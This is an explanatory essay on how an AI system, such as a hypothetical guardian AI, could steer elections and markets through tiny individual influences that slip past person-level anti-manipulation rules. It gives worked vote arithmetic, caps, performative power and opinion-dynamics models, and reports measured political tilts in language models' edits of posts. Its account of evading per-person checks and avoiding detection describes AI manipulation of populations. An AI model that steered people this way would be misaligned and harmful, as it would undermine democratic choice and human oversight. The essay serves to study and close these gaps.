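# How AI Could Steer Populations Through Small Influences on Individuals

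## What person-by-person protection covers

Rules against manipulation usually protect people one at a time. They forbid deceiving, tricking or pressuring a person, and checking for a violation means looking at what happened to that person. But election results, market shares and fashions depend on many people's choices, and they can change completely when only a few people choose differently. An AI system that deals with millions of people might therefore follow these rules in every conversation and still strongly influence the overall result.

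Suppose 100,000 people in a town are about to vote on a new airport. Most of them look things up through the same AI system, which is not allowed to manipulate anyone. A typical question brings up ten accurate, relevant articles, five for the airport and five against. For the month before the vote, the system lists the five favourable articles first, though any voter can scroll down to the others. Without this ordering, No would have won by 400 votes. Yes wins if the ordering leads 201 No voters, about one in 500 of all voters, to switch. An inspector could interview all 100,000 voters and struggle to find one with a clear complaint, because those who used the system received accurate, relevant articles on both sides.

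### Guardian AI and non-interference clauses

The case matters most for a guardian AI, a hypothetical, very capable AI that has a limited mandate, such as preventing catastrophes, and is otherwise meant to leave people alone. Such an AI needs a non-interference clause, a rule that forbids it to interfere with human choices outside its mandate.

The AI researcher Ben Goertzel proposed one well-known version in *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* (2011). He imagined a system somewhat more intelligent than people, connected to worldwide surveillance and in control of a large force of robots. It would hold back dangerous technologies while humanity worked out how to handle the Singularity, the arrival of minds far beyond the human level. Goertzel wanted the AI to hand over control within 200 years, but his later journal article, *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity*,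 also allows for a nanny that prevents the Singularity permanently. A paper by Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, cited on LessWrong's *Nanny AI* page, suggests that building a safe nanny would require solving most of the problems that stand in the way of a safe AI without a limited mandate.

Ten years before Goertzel, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky described a more powerful and more discreet guardian. The "Sysop" in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) is a superintelligence that acts as an operating system for all the matter in the Solar System. It does whatever the inhabitants ask unless the request breaks certain citizenship rules, such as a request to kill someone, take more than one's share of resources, or upgrade somebody's mind against their will. A person who disliked the arrangement might hardly notice it, because they could do as they pleased with their own matter.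 But if they tried to turn it into a laser aimed at a neighbour's house, the command would fail. Yudkowsky wrote, "Omnipotence does not imply meddlesomeness." In a later post, *What I Think, If Not Why*, he pictured a superintelligence setting up a world with better rules and then "fading into the background", though he added that he could not simply program that preference in.

Most of the forbidden acts in Yudkowsky's list have an identifiable victim, so they suit a person-level clause, meaning a rule whose test applies to each person separately, such as "no one may be manipulated". (Goertzel's list of inhibitions, however, includes one that refers to what a strong majority would oppose.) A population-level clause instead applies its test to a collective result, such as an election outcome or a market share.

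Both guardians would also be active between catastrophes. A Sysop answers requests all day. Goertzel's nanny is connected to home automation and self-driving cars, and its goals include helping to end scarcity, so it would presumably distribute goods. Both would constantly decide what to mention first, when to mention it and what to offer. A guardian that provided no services would make fewer such decisions, but neither author proposed one.

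### What counts as manipulating a person

How much a person-level clause covers depends on what manipulation is, and philosophers disagree about that. Robert Noggle's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018, revised March 2026) sorts most of the competing accounts into three families. In Noggle's running example, Tonya plans to do one thing and Irving wants her to do another. Irving might nag her, exaggerate the advantages of his plan, make her feel guilty or make her doubt her own judgement.

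On one view, Irving manipulates Tonya when his influence *bypasses her reason*. Read literally, this would cover subliminal advertising and hypnosis (if they worked as well as people imagine) but almost nothing Irving actually does. Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum give a looser and more influential reading, which equates manipulation with hidden influence that the target does not notice and could not easily notice. That fits many psychological tricks but leaves out nagging and guilt trips, which are hard to miss.

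According to accounts based on *trickery*, the manipulator gets Tonya to adopt a faulty mental state, which may be a false belief, an emotion that does not suit the situation, or a fixation on something that has little bearing on her choice. Shakespeare's Iago does all of this to Othello. Nagging is a problem for these accounts too, since a nagged person may have no false beliefs.

*Pressure* accounts of manipulation start from cases like nagging. Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King describe a doctor who makes it clear that he will be upset if a patient refuses a drug. The patient is unconvinced but takes it to stay on good terms with him. The doctor has not coerced her, because she could have refused, but refusing would have been awkward. Other philosophers count either trickery or pressure as manipulation, and Shlomo Cohen has argued that manipulation has no sharp boundary, only clearer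 and less clear cases.

Each of these accounts describes an influencer and a target, and its test is either the state of the target's mind or the way the influencer went about changing it. The definitions leave out how many other people the influencer is dealing with at the same time and what their choices add up to, which matters for a clause that has to protect a population.

The verdict on the airport case depends on which account is used. The system puts no pressure on voters. It also seems not to trick them, because the articles are true and relevant, although one could argue that the order draws too much attention to one half of them. Hidden influence seems the best objection, since voters do not know why they see the favourable articles first. A clause based on this definition might well forbid the scheme. But if the system displayed a notice that it lists articles in favour of the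 airport first, the influence would no longer be hidden, and it might still work on at least some voters.

The system's operator could also argue that something has to come first. Defenders of "nudges", small changes in how choices are presented that are meant to help people choose better, often make a similar argument. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy has a good reply. Passengers on a packed subway car cannot help bumping into one another, but that does not entitle a man to bump a rival for a job out of the door to make the rival late for his interview. Similarly, having to choose some order does not excuse choosing one for its effect. The operator therefore needs a better defence, though the reply does not show that the ordering is manipulation. Philosophers have reached no consensus on which psychological mechanisms make a nudge manipulative.

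Broadening the clause's definition to include any non-rational influence, as a way to close the gap, would also cover dressing up for a job interview and graphic warnings about smoking. A guardian AI under that rule would have little freedom even to choose its tone of voice, because tone can influence people non-rationally too.

### The gap in logical form

Write M(*i*) for "the AI manipulates person *i*" and S for "the AI steers the collective result". If the AI keeps to a person-level clause, M(*i*) is false for every *i*. It does not follow that S is false:

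(for every *i*, not M(*i*)) does not entail (not S).

The inference is valid only with the added premise that nobody can steer a collective result without manipulating at least one person. An AI can change the outcome of a vote by causing people to vote differently, as it does with 201 people in the airport case, but many ways of causing people to act differently are not manipulation. A friend who mentions that the polls close at eight may cause someone to vote, but doesn't manipulate anyone on any of the three accounts. A collective result can also change without anyone acting differently. When a party redraws electoral districts in its own favour, every voter can vote exactly as before and the other side still loses seats.

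A population-level clause would also be inadequate on its own, because it would leave individuals exposed. Irving can manipulate Tonya all year, for example, without affecting any election. The clause could therefore only supplement the person-level one.

Research on groups of AI agents shows a similar gap. *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (2026) cites evidence that populations of interacting agents develop strong collective biases even when the individual agents have none, and concludes that one cannot reliably infer collective behaviour from the individuals alone. The parallel is only partial, because those biases arise from the agents' interaction and not from anyone's steering. Still, the finding counts against assuming that a group is fine because each member passes a check.

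All this is easy to establish, because one coherent counterexample, even an unlikely one, is enough to show that one claim doesn't follow from another. Experiments are needed to find out how far an AI could actually move a vote or a market in this way.

### Three ways into the gap

The airport scheme uses *a tiny push on everyone*, showing all voters the same slightly biased list. The list makes no difference to nearly all of them, and the few it sways cannot tell that it did. Some philosophers call this stochastic manipulation, because it is unlikely to change any given person's behaviour but noticeably changes a group's.

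The AI could instead provide *an ordinary service selectively*, for example by reminding people to vote only in the neighbourhoods that want the airport. Those who get a reminder receive accurate and probably welcome help, and normally nobody owes the others one. Any wrong here lies in the choice of recipients, which an inspector can't see by examining any one of them. This seems more worrying than the tilted list, where an inspector applying a person-level clause could at least find a questionable ordering.

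The remaining way is *a change in what is available to all*. For example, an AI that used to write a plain summary of the airport's noise study on request might stop doing so for everyone. Voters would still reason as well as before about the material they have. The philosopher Joseph Raz, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, held that manipulation, unlike coercion, "does not interfere with a person's options" and instead perverts the way a person decides. If he is right, withdrawing an option is not manipulation. It is not obviously coercion either, because the AI threatens no one, so a clause that forbids only manipulation and coercion could miss it.

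Not everyone draws the line where Raz does. The political scientist William Riker described one kind of political manipulation as "structuring the world so you can win", with gerrymandering among the examples. The philosopher Joel Rudinow imagined a man who tries to get into a psychiatric ward by faking a suicide threat, which fools a police officer into bringing him in. The psychiatrist sees through the act, but hospital rules oblige her to admit him at the officer's request. It seems natural to say that he manipulated her too, even though he gave her no false belief. Claudia Mills, by contrast, reserves the word "manipulation" for changes inside the target's mind. A drafter who sides with Riker and Rudinow can bring some changes in availability under a person-level clause, but would then have to say which ones, since shops and libraries change what they offer every week.

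### Ranking, timing and availability

An AI has three everyday ways to influence people's choices. *Ranking* is the order of options, as when a cafeteria manager puts the fruit at eye level and the cake on the bottom shelf. *Timing* is when people see an option. A delivery app that sends a discount at half past five catches customers who are wondering about dinner, while the same discount at nine in the morning is mostly wasted. *Availability* is whether people see the option at all. When a corner shop stops stocking one brand of cola, many of its customers buy the other.

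Any of these levers can be combined with any of the routes into the gap. An AI can tilt a ranking for everyone or only for undecided voters. It can show the whole town the airport's noise figures three weeks before the vote and the job figures the day before, so that everybody sees both. None of these levers requires the AI to say anything false or persuasive.

*Aggregate steering* is moving a collective result in a chosen direction through influences that are each too small or too ordinary to count as manipulation. The definition excludes lies and threats, however many people they reach, because a person-level clause already forbids them. People disagree about what counts as manipulation, and the broader the account, the fewer cases count as aggregate steering.

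### Deliberate steering and steering as a by-product

The phrase "in a chosen direction" fits an AI that wants the airport. But an AI pursuing a different goal could cause the same shift in votes. For example, it might list the favourable articles first because they are shorter and people finish reading them.

*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) offers two concepts that help separate these cases. A system has an *incentive* to influence people if doing so increases the reward it receives in training. For instance, a recommender system rewarded for users' engagement can gain from making those users more predictable. A system with such an incentive may still lack the data or capacity to act on it. A system has *intent* if one can understand it as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective. This concept is meant to distinguish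 deliberate, systematic patterns from incidental effects, but it is hard to apply because the proposed criteria tend to require access to the system's model of the world and its goals.

Noggle discusses a case that falls between the two. An algorithm tries out variations of a website and keeps whichever ones increase some target behaviour, such as voting for a certain candidate. It may settle on elements that we would call manipulative if a person had picked them, although the algorithm has nothing like a person's intentions. One could say that manipulation doesn't require intent, that it does and so this is not manipulation, or that machines manipulate only in a looser sense. One could also say that the fault is a lack of care, by the system or its designer, about how the influence works. The candidate gains the same votes whichever answer we choose.

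Some by-products do not even serve the system's objective. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) cites research in which access to generative AI improved individuals' creative work but made the group's output less diverse, which presumably nobody wanted. *GenAI as an 'Invisible Hand' in Opinion Dynamics* (2026) describes both unintended and deliberate influence: people adopt the biases and statistical tendencies of AI output along with the output itself, and observers suspect governments of manipulating training data to plant an ideology in it.

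A non-interference clause may need to cover both deliberate steering and unintended effects. If it forbids only deliberate steering, someone has to prove intent, and the clause misses both the AI that prefers short articles and the recommender that seeks engagement. If it forbids every effect on collective results, the guardian can do nothing, because even stopping a pandemic changes elections and markets. The distinction may also be less clear for a very capable AI. A guardian that can forecast catastrophes could probably forecast how its article order will affect a close vote. If it then keeps that order, the effect is a by-product that it knew about and could have avoided.

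## How small changes in individual odds decide a collective outcome

The airport scheme needs only 201 votes because the town is small and the vote is close. An AI would usually have to move many more votes to change a national election, but it could also reach many more people. Its overall effect is also easier to predict with more people, because chance differences in how individuals respond tend to average out.

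### One election, worked through

Suppose 10 million people vote in an election between candidates A and B. Nine million have already made up their minds. The other million look for information through an AI system that lists articles favourable to A first. They would otherwise split evenly, but the ordering leads 2 in every 100 of them to vote for A instead of B.

Each switched vote changes the margin by two, because A gains a vote and B loses one. The 20,000 switched votes therefore change the margin by 40,000 votes, or 0.4 percentage points. If the AI had instead got 20,000 extra supporters of A to the polls, the margin would have changed by only 20,000.

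Each undecided voter's chance of choosing A rises from 50% to 52%. Even someone who knew this couldn't identify who switched, because 50 of every 52 undecided voters who chose A would have done so anyway.

The total is much easier to forecast. If *n* people each switch with probability *p*, independently of one another, the expected number of switches is *np*. The standard deviation, which measures how far chance typically moves the number from its expected value, is the square root of *np*(1 − *p*). Here that is

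√(1,000,000 × 0.02 × 0.98) = 140.

If each of a million undecided voters independently has a 2% chance of switching, then about 95% of the time between 19,720 and 20,280 of them would switch. In a group of only 100, the expected number is 2 and the standard deviation is 1.4, and about 13% of such groups would contain nobody who switched.

In practice, the AI's main difficulty would be estimating *p*. If it expected 2 in 100 to switch and only 1.5 in 100 did, it would fall 5,000 votes short, far more than chance could explain. It could improve the estimate by trying different orders on small groups, but because ballots are secret, it would have to rely on clicks, questions and polls.

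An AI could also know the size of the shift without knowing who will win. Suppose the best forecast is a tie, and the standard deviation of the forecast margin is 3 points. Without the ordering, B would have about a 5% chance of winning by less than 0.4 points, so the ordering raises A's chance of winning only from 50% to about 55%. An AI that did the same in 100 equally uncertain elections could expect to change about five results, though it couldn't predict which ones.

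### Thresholds, shares and trends

The effect of 20,000 switched choices depends on how the choices combine. An election has a *threshold*, so the 40,000-vote change alters the result if B was going to win by 30,000 votes but not if B was going to win by a million. In the 2000 US presidential election, the winner's margin was below 0.4 percentage points in Florida, New Mexico, Wisconsin and Iowa, according to the Federal Election Commission's *2000 Presidential General Election Results*. Shifting the margin by 0.4 points towards Al Gore in every state would have changed only Florida's result, but that would have made him president. The same shift towards George W. Bush would have given him the other three states, but he won the presidency without them.

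In a market, each firm's share is usually what matters, so every customer counts. If 20,000 of 10 million customers switch from one brand to another, the first loses 0.2 percentage points of market share and the second gains them, however far apart the two were. An AI that steers a market therefore doesn't need the brands to be close in size, and it may gain again each time those customers return to buy. Some markets also have thresholds, because a small firm may have to close once its sales no longer cover its costs.

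In a self-reinforcing *trend*, early choices influence later ones. A restaurant that looks full attracts more diners, and a song near the top of the charts attracts more listeners. The final effect can be much larger than the initial push, but it is harder to predict because few people are involved at the start. An AI's recommendation might sway five of the first 100 people who hear a song, or none, and the song's later success may depend on that difference. An AI may therefore be able to influence a trend more easily than an election, but with less control over the result.

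An AI could also start a trend by publishing a forecast. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) discusses predictions that change what they predict. If a platform predicts that a visitor will like a video and so displays it prominently, the visitor becomes more likely to watch it. Traffic forecasts can have the opposite effect, because drivers switch to the road that is predicted to be quiet and fill it up.

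In the 1950s the economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, asked whether a public forecast could still come true if publishing it changed the result. If R(*y*) is the result when a forecaster publishes *y*, the forecast comes true when *y* = R(*y*). They showed that at least one such *y* exists whenever R is continuous, meaning a slightly different forecast never causes a sudden jump in the result.

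More than one forecast may come true if published. Suppose people buy a gadget mainly because they expect others to buy it, so that a forecast of 10% leads 10% to buy it and a forecast of 60% leads 60% to. An AI that knew this could steer the market by choosing which forecast to publish, and its prediction would be accurate either way. A rule against deception would have trouble forbidding this.

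### The cap that a person-level clause would need

A drafter might try to close the gap by putting a number into the person-level clause: the AI may not change anyone's probability of voting for a candidate by more than *e*. If the AI reaches *N* voters and pushes all of them in the same direction as far as the clause allows, it moves *Ne* votes on average and changes the margin by 2*Ne*. To protect a race with a margin of *m* votes, the clause needs 2*Ne* < *m*, and therefore

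*e* < *m* / 2*N*.

The airport vote was decided by 400 votes among 100,000 voters, so its cap is 1 in 500. If the AI reaches every voter, the caps for the four close states of 2000 are as follows.

| State | Votes cast | Winner's margin | Largest change allowed in anyone's probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Florida | 5,963,110 | 537 | about 1 in 22,000 |
| New Mexico | 598,605 | 366 | about 1 in 3,300 |
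| Wisconsin | 2,598,607 | 5,708 | about 1 in 910 |
| Iowa | 1,315,563 | 4,144 | about 1 in 635 |

New Mexico's margin was smaller than Florida's, but its cap is looser because far fewer people voted there. A service that reached only a million of Florida's voters could also have a looser cap, about 1 in 3,700. But nobody knows beforehand which race will be close, so the clause needs a cap strict enough for the closest race it is meant to protect. The tilted list in the worked election moves each undecided voter by 2 in 100, which is more than 400 times the Florida cap.

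Unfortunately, so would most useful services. A voter who cares mainly about taxes may ask what each candidate would do about them, and an accurate answer could change her probability of voting for A by tens of percentage points. The AI could comply by refusing every question that bears on an election, but that would rule out many questions about petrol prices, crime and hospital waiting times, which also affect votes. The refusals would also change some votes, by keeping people from learning things that would have changed their minds.

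Loosening the cap doesn't solve this, because the cap limits the size of each change regardless of direction. If accurate answers about taxes move 30,000 people to A and 30,000 to B, the margin doesn't change, even though the AI has had a large effect on many individuals. A cap of 5 in 100 would forbid many of those answers and still allow the tilted list.

The cap's baseline is also unclear. An auditor could compare a person's probability with what it would have been without any AI, with the articles in random order, or with last year's version of the system. With any of these baselines, the auditor would need an enormous sample to detect a change of 1 in 22,000.

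### The same problem in differential privacy

Computer scientists have studied a guarantee with a similar structure, called *differential privacy*. It protects people whose records are in a database, such as hospital patients, while letting analysts compute statistics from those records. Typically, an algorithm adds random noise to each answer so that the answer hardly depends on any one person's record. Dwork and Roth (2014), in *The Algorithmic Foundations of Differential Privacy*, describe it as a promise to each person that allowing the use of their data will not affect them. The idea is now standard enough that the US standards agency NIST has published official guidance on it, *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and colleagues, 2025).

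The definition, as Vadhan (2017), in *The Complexity of Differential Privacy*, gives it, compares two databases *x* and *x*′ that differ in one person's record. An algorithm M is ε-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set T of possible answers,

Pr[M(*x*) is in T] ≤ exp(ε) × Pr[M(*x*′) is in T].

With ε = 0.1, one person's record can change the probability of any answer by a factor of at most exp(0.1), or about 1.11.

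The guarantee is weaker for a group than for one person. Changing one record multiplies the probability of a given result by at most exp(ε), so changing *k* records multiplies it by at most exp(*k*ε). With ε = 0.1, the limit is a factor of 2.7 for ten people and 148 for 50 people, which is too loose to guarantee much. According to *Calibrating Noise for Group Privacy in Subsampled Mechanisms*, group privacy is often an afterthought. Similarly, if each voter's probability of choosing a candidate can change by at most *e*, the candidate's expected total among *N* voters can change by up to *Ne* votes.

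Differential privacy has this weakness by design, because the point of the analysis is to learn about populations. Dwork (2011) gives the example of Mary, a smoker whose insurance premiums rise after a study shows that smoking causes cancer. Her premiums would have risen whether or not her record was in the data, so the harm comes from the finding, not from her participation. The finding may also help her, if it leads her to quit smoking. But someone who drafts a non-interference clause may expect that protecting each person will also protect the population.

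The guarantee can be made strict enough to protect large groups, but answers become less accurate as the group grows. Suppose an analyst asks what fraction of people in a database of one million smoke, with ε = 0.1. A standard method adds noise with a typical size of 1/(ε*n*), where *n* is the number of people, which here is only 0.001 percentage points. Giving groups of *k* people the protection that one person had means dividing ε by *k*, which multiplies the noise by *k*. For groups of 1,000, the noise is about 1 percentage point. For the whole database it is 1,000 percentage points, so the analyst would learn nothing from the answer. As Vadhan notes, the definition is no longer useful once ε falls below 1/*n*. The voting cap has a similar limit at 1/2*N*, where even an AI that pushed every voter the same way could change the expected margin by only one vote. A cap that strict would protect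 practically any election, but a service could meet it only by having almost no effect on how people vote.

Repeated use makes both guarantees harder to keep. Running *k* analyses on the same people can multiply ε by up to *k*, and an AI that obeys a cap in each answer can exceed it over a campaign. If a voter asks 30 questions, the Florida cap allows a change of only about 1 in 670,000 per answer. Vadhan also proves a better bound for privacy, in which the loss grows roughly with the square root of *k* if one accepts a small probability of failure. This bound is better because answers that point in opposite directions partly offset each other. An AI that steers would push in the same direction every time, so a drafter couldn't rely on a similar improvement.

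In both cases, a limit on each person's contribution can be far too loose for a large group. The analogy is imperfect, because the influence runs from people's data to an output in one case and from an output to people in the other.

### Performative power

A cap on individuals describes what an AI may do. To measure what it could do to a population, one can use *performative power*, which Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, define as

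P = sup over *f* in F of (1/|U|) × Σ over *u* in U of E[dist(z(*u*), z_*f*(*u*))].

U is the set of people who deal with a platform, and |U| is their number. F is the set of changes the platform could make to its algorithm. For each person *u*, z(*u*) describes their current behaviour and z_*f*(*u*) describes what it would be if the platform made change *f*. The function dist measures the distance between the two, and E averages that distance over chance. Adding up the results for everyone and dividing by |U| gives the average change in behaviour that *f* would cause. Performative power is the largest such average that any change in F could produce, which is what "sup" means.

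In the election example, let U be the million undecided voters, and let z(*u*) be 1 if *u* votes for A and 0 otherwise. The tilted list changes 2 votes in every 100, so the platform's performative power is at least 0.02. It may be higher, because another ordering might change more votes.

However, the formula counts all changes as positive. If the tilted list wins over 3 in 100 voters but annoys another 1 in 100 so much that they switch to B, the average change is 0.04, although the net gain for A is only 0.02. If 2 in 100 switched each way, the average change would still be 0.04, but the election result would stay the same. Averaging the signed changes, with +1 for a switch to A and −1 for a switch to B, would measure steering.

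The signed average can never be larger than the average of absolute changes, so low performative power guarantees that a platform can't steer a vote very far. A platform with high performative power can change a lot of behaviour, but perhaps in no particular direction. Hardt and colleagues treat performative power as a sign that a market deserves investigation, since showing harm takes further argument.

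The effect of any action available to a platform gives a lower bound on its power, so one can show that it has power without knowing its best option. Hardt and colleagues use an earlier study of search advertising by Sridhar Narayanan and Kirthi Kalyanam, in which moving an advert from the second slot to the first produced 0.0048 extra clicks each time it appeared, a 21% increase over the second slot's usual rate. If one user's clicks don't affect another's, the search engine's performative power over clicks is at least 0.0048, which is more than 100 times the Florida cap. A similar ranking of political articles could still stay within the cap if no more than about one in 100 of the extra clicks changed a vote. To steer the outcome, the platform would also have to give the better slot to the same side every time.

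Power over a whole population also depends on how many people are reached. The tilted list sways 2 in 100 undecided voters, who make up a tenth of the electorate, so it sways 2 in 1,000 voters overall. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner do a similar calculation for a price-comparison site that competes with Google's own. They suppose that Google supplies 80% of the site's search traffic, and that 70% of this arrives while the site is among the top two results. Powermeter, an experiment with a browser extension, suggested that Google could divert up to 66% of clicks from the top result. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner reduce this figure by a fifth to allow for the second position. Multiplying these figures suggests that Google could divert about 30% of the site's search traffic. The psychologists Robert Epstein and Ronald Robertson use a similar multiplication to estimate which election margins a search engine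 could overturn.

Performative power also limits how much a system can gain by steering. A system that predicts behaviour can become more accurate by learning what people already do, or by steering them towards behaviour that is easier to predict. Hardt and colleagues prove that the extra accuracy from steering is at most proportional to P, under a condition on how the system measures its errors. Steering can therefore improve a platform's accuracy only if the platform has power over its users.

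The same paper uses a simple market model to work out what gives a firm this power. In the model, people change their behaviour to get a favourable decision from the firm, as when video makers change their videos to rank higher. They make more effort when they value the service more highly than the alternatives, so monopolies have the most power and good alternatives reduce a firm's power. A firm also has more power when it treats each user individually. If two firms offer perfect substitutes and people always choose the better offer, neither firm has any power.

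A guardian AI would probably have no rival, offer something much better than the alternatives and treat each user individually, so it would have great power by all three of the model's criteria. But voters reading articles differ a lot from video makers chasing a ranking. The result about competition may even be too optimistic for voters, because it relies on people leaving for a better offer, and people who haven't noticed that a list is biased have no reason to leave.

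### When small effects cancel

Many small influences act on voters at once, and they often cancel out. Suppose the million undecided voters read 10,000 local newspapers instead of using the AI. Each paper has 100 undecided readers, and its slant switches two of them. If the papers' slants are independent and equally likely to favor either side, most of the switches cancel, and one side typically has a net gain of about 200 votes (2 × √10,000). If one AI replaces the newspapers and influences each reader just as strongly, all the switches go the same way and the net gain is 20,000 votes.

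An accidental bias in a widely used AI, such as a preference for short articles when A's happen to be shorter, adds up in the same way.

Rival AIs can also offset each other, but the stronger influence still has a net effect. If an AI that favours A reaches 600,000 of the undecided voters and an equally effective one that favours B reaches the other 400,000, A still gains 4,000 votes. Different companies' AIs also don't necessarily have different biases. Hardt and colleagues show that when firms in their model collude, together they have as much power as a monopoly. Services built on the same underlying AI model might favour the same side even without colluding.

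The losing side may also fight back. If B's campaign saw itself falling behind, it could advertise more, even without knowing about the ordering. But a poll of 1,000 people has a margin of error of about 3 points, so a loss of 0.4 points would rarely stand out. If the AI changed the order only in the last week, the campaign would also have little time to react. Firms are in a better position because they see their own sales every day and can cut prices when sales drop. Both campaigns and firms need a way to reach people without going through the AI. If most voters got their information through a guardian AI, that AI might also decide when they saw B's reply.

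## How people's influence on each other enlarges a small bias

The calculations so far treated each voter's response as separate, but voters talk to one another. Someone who changes their mind because of a tilted list may persuade a neighbour who never used the AI. An AI may also affect those conversations by rewriting people's posts or choosing whose posts they see. Researchers in *opinion dynamics*, the mathematical study of how people's views change as they influence each other, have modelled how far such effects can spread.

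### The Friedkin-Johnsen model

Noah Friedkin and Eugene Johnsen's 1990 model extends an older one by Morris DeGroot, in which people repeatedly replace their opinion with a weighted average of their neighbours' opinions until everyone agrees. Real groups rarely reach full agreement, so Friedkin and Johnsen let each person stay partly attached to an *innate opinion*.

An opinion in the model is a number, here from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour). Person *i* starts with the innate opinion x_*i*(0) and updates in rounds:

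x_*i*(*t*+1) = *s_i* x_*i*(0) + (1 − *s_i*) × Σ over *j* of W_*ij* x_*j*(*t*).

The number *s_i* is the person's *stubbornness*, the weight they give to their innate opinion. *W_ij* is the share of their attention that goes to person *j*, and each person's shares add up to 1.

Suppose Ann's innate opinion of the airport is 0.2 and her stubbornness is 0.3. She listens equally to two friends, whose opinions are 0.6 and 0.8. Their average is 0.7, so her next opinion is 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.55. Her friends update at the same time, so in the next round she hears slightly different opinions, but her innate opinion always has a weight of 0.3. If everyone is at least a little stubborn, opinions eventually settle, usually without full agreement.

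### Adding an AI to the conversation

Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, put an AI between the speaker and the listener. When someone with opinion *x* posts something, other people perceive

f(*x*) = *mx* + (1 − *m*)ν.

Here *m*, a number between 0 and 1, measures how faithfully the AI preserves opinions, and ν is its *neutral point*, the one opinion it leaves unchanged. The AI moves every other opinion towards ν, for example by polishing the speaker's post or adding context for the reader. Either way, the effect is as if everyone had an extra neighbour who always held opinion ν.

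Suppose everyone's stubbornness is 0.3, *m* is 0.9, the average innate opinion is 0.45 and the AI's neutral point is 0.95. If the AI edited everyone's innate opinion once, the average would rise by 0.1 × (0.95 − 0.45) = 0.05. Tsirtsis and colleagues call this rise the *one-off bias*.

In the first round, listeners give a weight of 0.7 to what they hear, so the average opinion rises by 0.7 × 0.05 = 0.035. In the second round people speak from these higher opinions. The AI passes on 0.9 of the rise and listeners give it a weight of 0.7, which adds another 0.63 × 0.035 = 0.022. Every further increase is 0.63 times the one before, and together they add up to 0.035 / (1 − 0.63), or about 0.095. The average therefore settles at about 0.545, on the other side of the midpoint. In general,

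long-run shift = (1 − *s*) / (*s* + (1 − *s*)(1 − *m*)) × one-off bias.

In the example the factor is 0.7 / 0.37, or about 1.9.

Tsirtsis and colleagues prove this formula under four conditions: everyone is equally stubborn, the AI handles every message, the AI's effect follows the straight-line formula above, and everyone receives as much attention in total as they give. The last condition holds, for example, when any two friends influence each other equally.

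The factor is above 1 only if *m*(1 − *s*) is greater than *s*. Conversation therefore shrinks the bias if people give at least half the weight to their innate opinions. With a stubbornness of 0.6, the one-off bias of 0.05 causes a shift of only 0.031.

A more faithful AI has a higher factor but a smaller total effect. If *m* is 0.99, the one-off bias is 0.005, the factor is 2.3 and the final shift is 0.011. This is a problem for a clause that limits how much an AI may change any one post, because the limit understates the effect on the average, and the understatement is proportionally largest when the edits are small.

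However, an average opinion above the midpoint doesn't guarantee a majority. Suppose 60% of people start at 0.25 and 40% at 0.75, which also gives an average of 0.45, and everyone listens equally to everyone else. Without the AI, the two groups settle at 0.39 and 0.54. With it, they settle at 0.48 and 0.63. The larger group is still just below the midpoint, so No would win a vote. A slightly stronger bias would move that whole group above the midpoint at once.

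The shift also fades once the AI stops editing, shrinking by 30% in each round, because innate opinions never change in this model. To affect a vote, the AI would have to keep editing until shortly before polling day.

### How language models change people's posts

In 2026, LinkedIn withdrew a tool for improving users' posts that it had offered for more than two years. Tsirtsis and colleagues tested whether such tools shift opinions by giving nine language models two tasks on 13 contested topics: improving real Twitter posts and turning one-sentence arguments into posts. They told the models to keep the user's voice and meaning, and used a set of five classifiers to score each text from 0 to 1 before and after the models rewrote it.

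With few exceptions, each model had a statistically significant tilt on each topic. When Google's gemma-3-12b-it improved Twitter posts, for example, it made them more favourable to feminism, abortion, Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump, and less favourable to atheism. Models from different companies mostly had similar tilts, perhaps because their training data overlap.

The main analysis leaves out posts that changed sides, because a user would probably notice and reject them. Such reversals were common for some topics, mostly in the direction of the model's tilt. The table compares gemma-3-12b-it with OpenAI's newer gpt-5.6-luna.

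| Topic | Gemma: against → in favour | Gemma: in favour → against | GPT: against → in favour | GPT: in favour → against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feminism | 60.8% | 0.4% | 18.8% | 0.9% |
| Acknowledging climate change | 56.7% | 6.4% | 14.9% | 0.6% |
| Gun control | 31.6% | 0.2% | 20.8% | 0.6% |
| Abortion (Twitter posts) | 16.6% | 1.7% | 5.6% | 0.9% |
| Atheism | 1.3% | 19.3% | 3.6% | 1.5% |
| Death penalty | 0.3% | 21.8% | 1.6% | 11.2% |

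Some of these reversals are probably scoring errors, since the classifiers correctly classified only 82% to 93% of the human-written texts on these topics. Others are obvious. One Twitter user asked whether the country was so desperate that it would consider a woman over 60 as president, and Qwen3-32B turned this into a post praising the resilience and wisdom of such a candidate.

A model's stated opinion does not reliably predict the tilt of its edits. Opinion and tilt were only moderately correlated (r = 0.41), and on atheism the models expressed a positive opinion but tended to edit posts against it. An operator can also change the tilt easily. Adding a sentence telling gemma-3-12b-it that it supported conservative views weakened its tilt in favour of abortion, and the strongest wording reversed the tilt.

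### Simulations on a real network

Real networks don't meet several of the formula's conditions. Some people have far more followers than others, and not everyone uses the AI. Tsirtsis and colleagues therefore simulated the process on part of the Twitter network, with about 81,000 users and 1.8 million follower ties. They took the AI's effect from their measurements of gemma-3-12b-it, so the effect no longer followed a straight line. They gave the users invented opinions, clustered around 0.25 and 0.75, and slightly different levels of stubbornness.

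In one set of simulations, the average opinion on abortion started below the midpoint and stayed there when nobody used the AI. The average rose as more people used the AI. When 60% of users had the AI edit their posts, the long-run shift was up to 8.9 times the one-off bias. The shift was greatest when the two sides were almost equal in size and the AI favoured the smaller one. Simulations on Facebook and Google Plus networks gave similar results.

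The figure of 8.9 is the highest from a range of settings. Under the formula, a factor that large would require a stubbornness of about 0.1 or less, meaning that people gave their innate opinions hardly any weight. The shift can also be small even when the factor is high, if the one-off bias is very small. The simulations support the weaker conclusion that amplification does not depend on the formula's exact conditions and grows as people become less stubborn.

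### One instruction in Grok's prompt

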